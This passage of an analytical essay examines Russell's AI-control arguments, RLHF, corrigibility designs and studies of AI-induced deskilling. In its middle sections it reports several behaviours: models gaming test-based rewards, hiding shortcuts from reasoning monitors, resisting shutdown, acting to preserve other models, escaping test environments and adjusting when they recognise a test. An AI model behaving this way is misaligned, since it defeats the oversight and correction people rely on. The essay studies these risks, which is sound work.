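
Companies train their language models differently. They first train a neural network to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing, and then train it on examples of good answers. Both steps are imitation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. In the usual formula, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

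1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a lead of one point means that about 73 percent of comparisons should favour it. The company then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitator it started as. Companies also use rewards that need no human judge, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The result only partly fits the standard model. Ellis and colleagues treat learning from human preferences as another special case of an assistance game, in which the human acts only to inform the machine about the reward. After training, however, the reward model receives no new comparisons, and the language model keeps the habits it was rewarded for. Laidlaw and colleagues add that people judge one answer at a time, which gives the model little incentive to stay unsure and ask questions, and that people can be fooled into rating a bad answer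 highly. Still, a language model does learn something about what its user wants during a conversation, unlike a route-finder with a fixed cost function.

Russell stresses that the models learn by imitating people, which he thinks gives them human goals that they may adopt as their own. For example, someone who writes a job application wants the job. A good assistant should want her to get it, but an imitator might end up wanting a job for itself. Russell calls this a "fundamental mistake" in the approach, and better-written objectives wouldn't fix it.

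Some evidence suggests that models absorb more from people than their makers intended. *The persona selection model*, a blog post that compares language models to actors or authors, notes that Claude often appears to express frustration with difficult tasks, although nobody explicitly trained it to. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have copied this from people, who protect their families and even strangers. Copying is a more natural explanation than the essay's argument from fixed objectives, because a machine that pursues only its own task has no general reason to save another machine. But the researchers also consider that the models may have a broad aversion to harming others, which would be less worrying.

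In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their conclusion is plausible for pure imitation, because a machine that accurately predicts what a person would do should try to seize power about as often as a person in the same position would, and most people never try. The danger would grow if many copies worked together at high speed, or if the machine imitated people poorly in unfamiliar situations. Companies also train their systems by methods other than imitation, which the conclusion doesn't cover.

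The later training with rewards brings back the original problem of a badly specified objective. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of learning from human feedback and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

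Reward gaming is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. Penalising a model for discussing such shortcuts in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them rather than avoid them.

Such gaming supports Russell's premise that people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. It is stronger evidence than his stories about genies because experts choose the scores and can watch the results. It is weaker evidence that models have high scores as a goal, because a model may have kept the behavior that earned them without planning to get more. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also got out of their test environments. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) connects these incidents with Russell's warnings.

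Tests may not settle which account is right. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than good behaviour is of safety.

Today's models are probably best described as imitators whose behavior has been reshaped by rewards. Both of Russell's explanations for resistance, calculation and copying, could therefore apply to the same model.

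### Deference by rule and by principle

Current models don't defer in the way the off-switch theorem describes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares the off-switch game with an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models three tasks to complete and told them to allow shutdown. Some resisted. Most were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is normally supposed to take precedence.

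*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a blog post, describes experiments in which models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions explicitly gave it priority, even when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced. This is evidence against a strong drive to survive, at least in this setting. But a machine in the off-switch game defers because it can learn about the human's preferences from her decision. These models deferred when someone clearly stated the order of priority, so safety depends on someone remembering to state it.

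A developer could instead try to make that priority permanent by building machines that always put human control above their tasks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Nayebi that machines with lexicographic utilities can provably accept correction without any uncertainty about preferences. Such a machine ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. If obeying a shutdown order comes first and finishing the project second, the machine obeys whether the project is worth ten points or ten million. Unlike in the off-switch game, the machine's deference doesn't weaken as it becomes more confident about human preferences.

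This is an advantage over Russell's proposal, but the proof covers only machines that have such utilities. Nobody knows how to write a ranking directly into a large neural network, so a company has to train it in, using the kind of scores that models learn to game. The rule also has to define shutdown and human control well enough that a clever machine can't satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. That is still a specification problem, though a smaller one than describing everything people want.

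Another approach is to teach a model principles and the reasons behind them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how they should behave and explains why.

Teaching a model reasons may prepare it for new situations better than drilling it on answers, since no set of examples can cover every case. But for control, principles carry a risk that a strict rule doesn't, because a model that reasons from them might conclude that a particular shutdown is wrong. Russell's uncertain machine can reach the same conclusion if its prior is bad. A company can combine all of these methods, and it probably should, given how little anyone can prove about a trained network.

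### How the technical forecasts have fared

Russell wrote in "If We Succeed" that the language models of 2022 were trained on thousands of times more text than any human has read, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". That description is now out of date. Even the small model that Zeng and colleagues trained solved about four in five hard problems from mathematics competitions, which it could not have done by just repeating text.

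Working with people is harder for AI systems. Zeng and colleagues note that language models often attempt a solution before they understand what the user needs, and struggle to recover when their first approach fails. General-purpose AI in the essay's sense would also have to work well with people, so it probably does not exist yet.

Russell was more accurate about applications. He thought the coming decade might bring intelligent personal assistants, high-quality tutoring systems and search engines that answer questions instead of listing links. The assistants and the search engines arrived within a few years.

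Russell also called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data or computing power would be enough, and expected general-purpose AI to need conceptual breakthroughs. Models have improved greatly since then, but companies have changed their training methods as well as using more data and computing power, so the progress doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough. It also doesn't show that conceptual breakthroughs are needed, because many small improvements could add up to the same gain.

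In his boldest forecast, Russell thought it likely that by about 2032 AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns the whole task from data. He expected systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sounds. He admitted that many disagreed. AssistanceZero is a small step towards such systems, because it keeps explicit probabilities for the goal and plans with them. The leading general models have moved in the opposite direction, and the change Russell predicted now looks unlikely within the next six years.

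In the 2024 talk, Russell still held that large language models may be a detour and that scaling them up is "not the answer". His textbook co-author Norvig disagrees and thinks researchers already have the basic template for general-purpose AI, much as the Wright brothers did for the aeroplane.

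## What studies of people show about enfeeblement

Russell sees a danger that would remain even if researchers solved the problem of control. Obedient machines could run so much of civilisation that people turn into "lotus eaters", like the people in the *Odyssey* whose fruit made sailors forget about going home. Well-designed machines might recognise the danger and stand back so that people had to exert themselves. But "exertion is tiring", Russell writes, and people are short-sighted, so they might build machines that care a little less about human vigour and help a little more. He thinks this is a very slippery slope.

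Russell takes his picture of enfeeblement from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's characters live underground, each alone in a room where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. They spend their days giving and hearing lectures, and come to worship the Machine. When it starts to fail, they get used to the foul air and spoiled music because nobody understands the whole Machine any more, and they die when it stops.

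In an earlier podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell called such a future a disaster comparable to nuclear war and climate change. He argued that curiosity and competence don't come naturally and that people built them up over thousands of years of culture. He estimated that learning to be competent has taken about a trillion person-years, very roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. People made this effort because society would otherwise have broken down. Grades and Nobel Prizes also reward learning, but he suspected that the system could decay quickly once learning had no practical use.

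For enfeeblement to happen, people must lose skills when machines do the work, they must keep choosing those machines, and the losses must add up until a society can't run itself. Researchers have tested the loss of skill in some detail. They know much less about what people would choose, and very little about whole societies.

### Help now, worse work later

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants answered a series of fraction problems or reading questions, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments the assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. Before the last three questions the assistant disappeared without warning. Participants could skip any question, and in the fraction experiments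 their pay didn't depend on their answers. On those last three questions they did as follows:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could reach three with the AI's help. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other. In the second experiment they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in unaided performance shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping became small enough that it could be due to chance. The reading experiment found clearer effects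 on both measures, so the fall in unaided performance looks real, while the evidence on giving up is more mixed.

Some of the gap must come from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through eleven or twelve more fraction problems by themselves. Failing to gain a skill in this way differs from deskilling, which means losing a skill one already had. The difference may not matter much for Russell's argument, because a generation that never learns to do something ends up as dependent on machines as one that forgets how.

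How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use it. Those who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent, far more than people who never had it. They couldn't have learned fractions from an assistant they didn't use, so these groups probably differed in ability or effort from the start.

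*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied a skill closer to most people's work. It asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

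Shen and Tamkin reviewed screen recordings and identified six ways people used the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are too small to prove much, but their results fit the pattern for hints and answers in the fraction experiment.

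The largest gap was in debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, points out that people will need this skill to catch mistakes and oversee AI in high-stakes work. Enfeeblement could therefore make loss of control more likely, because people who can't tell when something has gone wrong won't know when to use an off switch.

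Making help slightly more expensive might reduce the damage. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Some people could pay a simulated assistant either 1.5 or 2.7 cents of their bonus to reveal one object's position. They asked for help 6.67 times on average at the low price and 3.33 times at the high one, though this difference is significant only by a lenient statistical test. When everyone worked alone again, the groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered expensive help and 92 for those offered none.

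The number of requests people made didn't predict how much they improved. Those who spent more of their time thinking before they asked improved slightly more, but Wu and colleagues didn't randomly assign thinking time, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who thinks first.

AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor designed to guide students reduced the harm. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and coached them. Their skill rose by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 84 percent of the original group.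 This gain is larger than the loss of 0.74 standard deviations that Shen and Tamkin measured. The results make most sense if people learn what they practise, so that the effect of an AI on their skills depends on whether it gets them to practise or does the work for them.

### Experienced doctors

A doctor with decades of experience has already learned her skills, so a fall in her performance would be better evidence of deskilling. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards,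 they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare AI-free examinations from the three months before AI arrived with AI-free examinations from the three months after, so anything else that changed in between could have affected the result. The centres belonged to a randomised trial in which AI was switched on or off by date, but this before-and-after comparison was not randomised.

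The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors or other differences between patients could explain part of it. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate, so there may have been fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors working without it had already lost some of their skill.

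In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. The rates for experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill in either group.

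Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors who worked without AI on some days still used it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a tool that didn't improve their results. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill among the beginners. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

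There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". Okumura's doctors maintained their detection rates without AI over three years, but they too were gaining experience. For now, deskilling among experienced doctors is a plausible risk supported by one worrying result.

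### Whether people choose the tools that weaken them

Some of the best evidence for Russell's view of human choice comes from study participants who used AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then gave stricter warnings, and about 25 percent still used it. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the people who had an assistant said they used it mainly to get answers.

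But these people were doing paid online tasks and had little reason to care about fractions or Trio. Someone who wants to become a programmer might choose differently. People also don't always want the most help they can get. Of the 82 people who could buy help with the logic puzzles, 33 appear never to have done so, although it cost only a cent or two. Most of the programmers who tried Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant preferred it to a more talkative one, even though it left the real decisions to them. Russell's slope needs only a general tendency to choose more help, though, and competition between companies could strengthen that tendency if products that do more for their users usually sell better.

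Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the habit could reinforce itself. Someone who gets used to answers in seconds may find that working alone feels slower, which makes them more likely to ask next time. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves. These experiments, which lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, provide no direct evidence for either mechanism.

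### From people to societies

Researchers can't run a randomised trial on a whole civilisation, and even long-term field data are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts of people training for elite skills practised in different ways, but couldn't show that AI caused the differences. Short experiments also don't measure what people learn with the time AI saves them. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, but people went on doing mathematics. Liu and colleagues reply that fractions and careful reading are steps towards harder skills, such as algebra and critical reasoning, so a child who skips them may never learn the harder ones.

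A society doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. Hardly anyone today could repair a power station, and this is fine as long as enough people can and they train their successors. A fall of 6 or even 17 points in an average score is therefore weak evidence of whether a society could still run itself. The main risk is probably that too few people will become experts. People become experts by doing beginners' work, and if machines do that work, the shortage may not show until the present experts retire. Societies could prevent this by paying people to practise, as airlines do when they send pilots to simulators, but only if somebody decides the skill is worth the money.

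Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a different account of how people could lose control of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies can ignore its voters' wages without losing much revenue. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) quotes a researcher who calls this "a civilization-scale problem".

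In Russell's account, people could stop the decline by choosing to make an effort. In Kulveit's, they might keep all their skills and still lose their influence, because a company that kept employing people out of principle would lose business to one that didn't. Individual self-restraint wouldn't help much there. Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but lower scores on fractions are much more relevant to Russell's version. The two processes could still reinforce each other, since people have less reason to learn if no employer needs them, and are easier to replace if they have learned less.

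### The person of 2022 or the person of 2035

Russell's remedy for lost control could, in principle, also address enfeeblement. The machine is supposed to satisfy people's preferences about their whole future, and he said in the 80,000 Hours interview that in the long run people don't want to be enfeebled. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, just as parents eventually stop tying their child's.

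The machine has to learn people's preferences from their behavior, and people who are offered an answer often take it. If it assumed that these choices reflected their long-term preferences, it would infer that people prefer ease, so it needs a model of human short-sightedness. It could build one from evidence that people also choose effort, as when they pay for music lessons or make their children go to school. But some people really do want an easier life, and the machine could mistake their considered choice for short-sightedness.

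Preferences also change with experience, which Russell calls their plasticity. He asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. Suppose that in 2022 Alice values being able to find her own way around a city at 5 points, and the ease of having a machine guide her at 3. She can't have both, because the skill fades if she doesn't use it. If the machine refuses to guide her, the Alice of 2035 still has the skill, values it at 5, and is glad. If it guides her, the Alice of 2035 has lost interest in the skill, values it at only 1, and is glad of the ease.

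Telling the machine to serve the Alice of 2035 doesn't settle what it should do, because its choice determines what she will prefer by then. Averaging her preferences over time has the same problem for every year after the first. Serving the Alice of 2022 does settle it, since the machine would refuse, but as a general rule this would hold people to preferences they might have good reason to outgrow. Russell points out that newborn babies have nothing like an adult's preferences, so any upbringing has to change their preferences.

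Because people's preferences can change, a machine could even score higher by enfeebling them. If being guided for years raised the value Alice puts on ease from 3 points to 6, a machine that counted her later satisfaction would score 6 by guiding her and only 5 by refusing. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. The introduction to the interview gives video recommendations as a possible example, since a system rewarded for viewing time may learn to push users towards strong political opinions that make their next click easier to predict. Forbidding machines to change what people want would also rule out most teaching.

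Refusing to help people is also hard to reconcile with deferring to them, which depends on their answers reflecting their interests. People become enfeebled when their requests go against their long-term interests, so a machine that protects them has to overrule them. Refusing to tie someone's shoelaces does little harm, but the same reasoning could lead a machine to refuse to be switched off.

A safer design would let people commit in advance to limits on the machine's help. Alice could tell the machine on Sunday to make her try every problem for ten minutes before it helps, and it would hold her to that on Monday. Wu and colleagues recommend similar features, such as delayed help and partial hints. Liu and colleagues expect user-controlled measures to help only slightly, and want companies to train AI to support people's long-term abilities instead.

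Either way, Alice can cancel the arrangement or buy a more obliging machine. A machine that is uncertain about her preferences may have a reason to hold back, but its uncertainty doesn't motivate her to keep it. In the interview, Russell looked to culture and education for that motivation, and asked how people could come to value learning enough to make the effort when they no longer have to.
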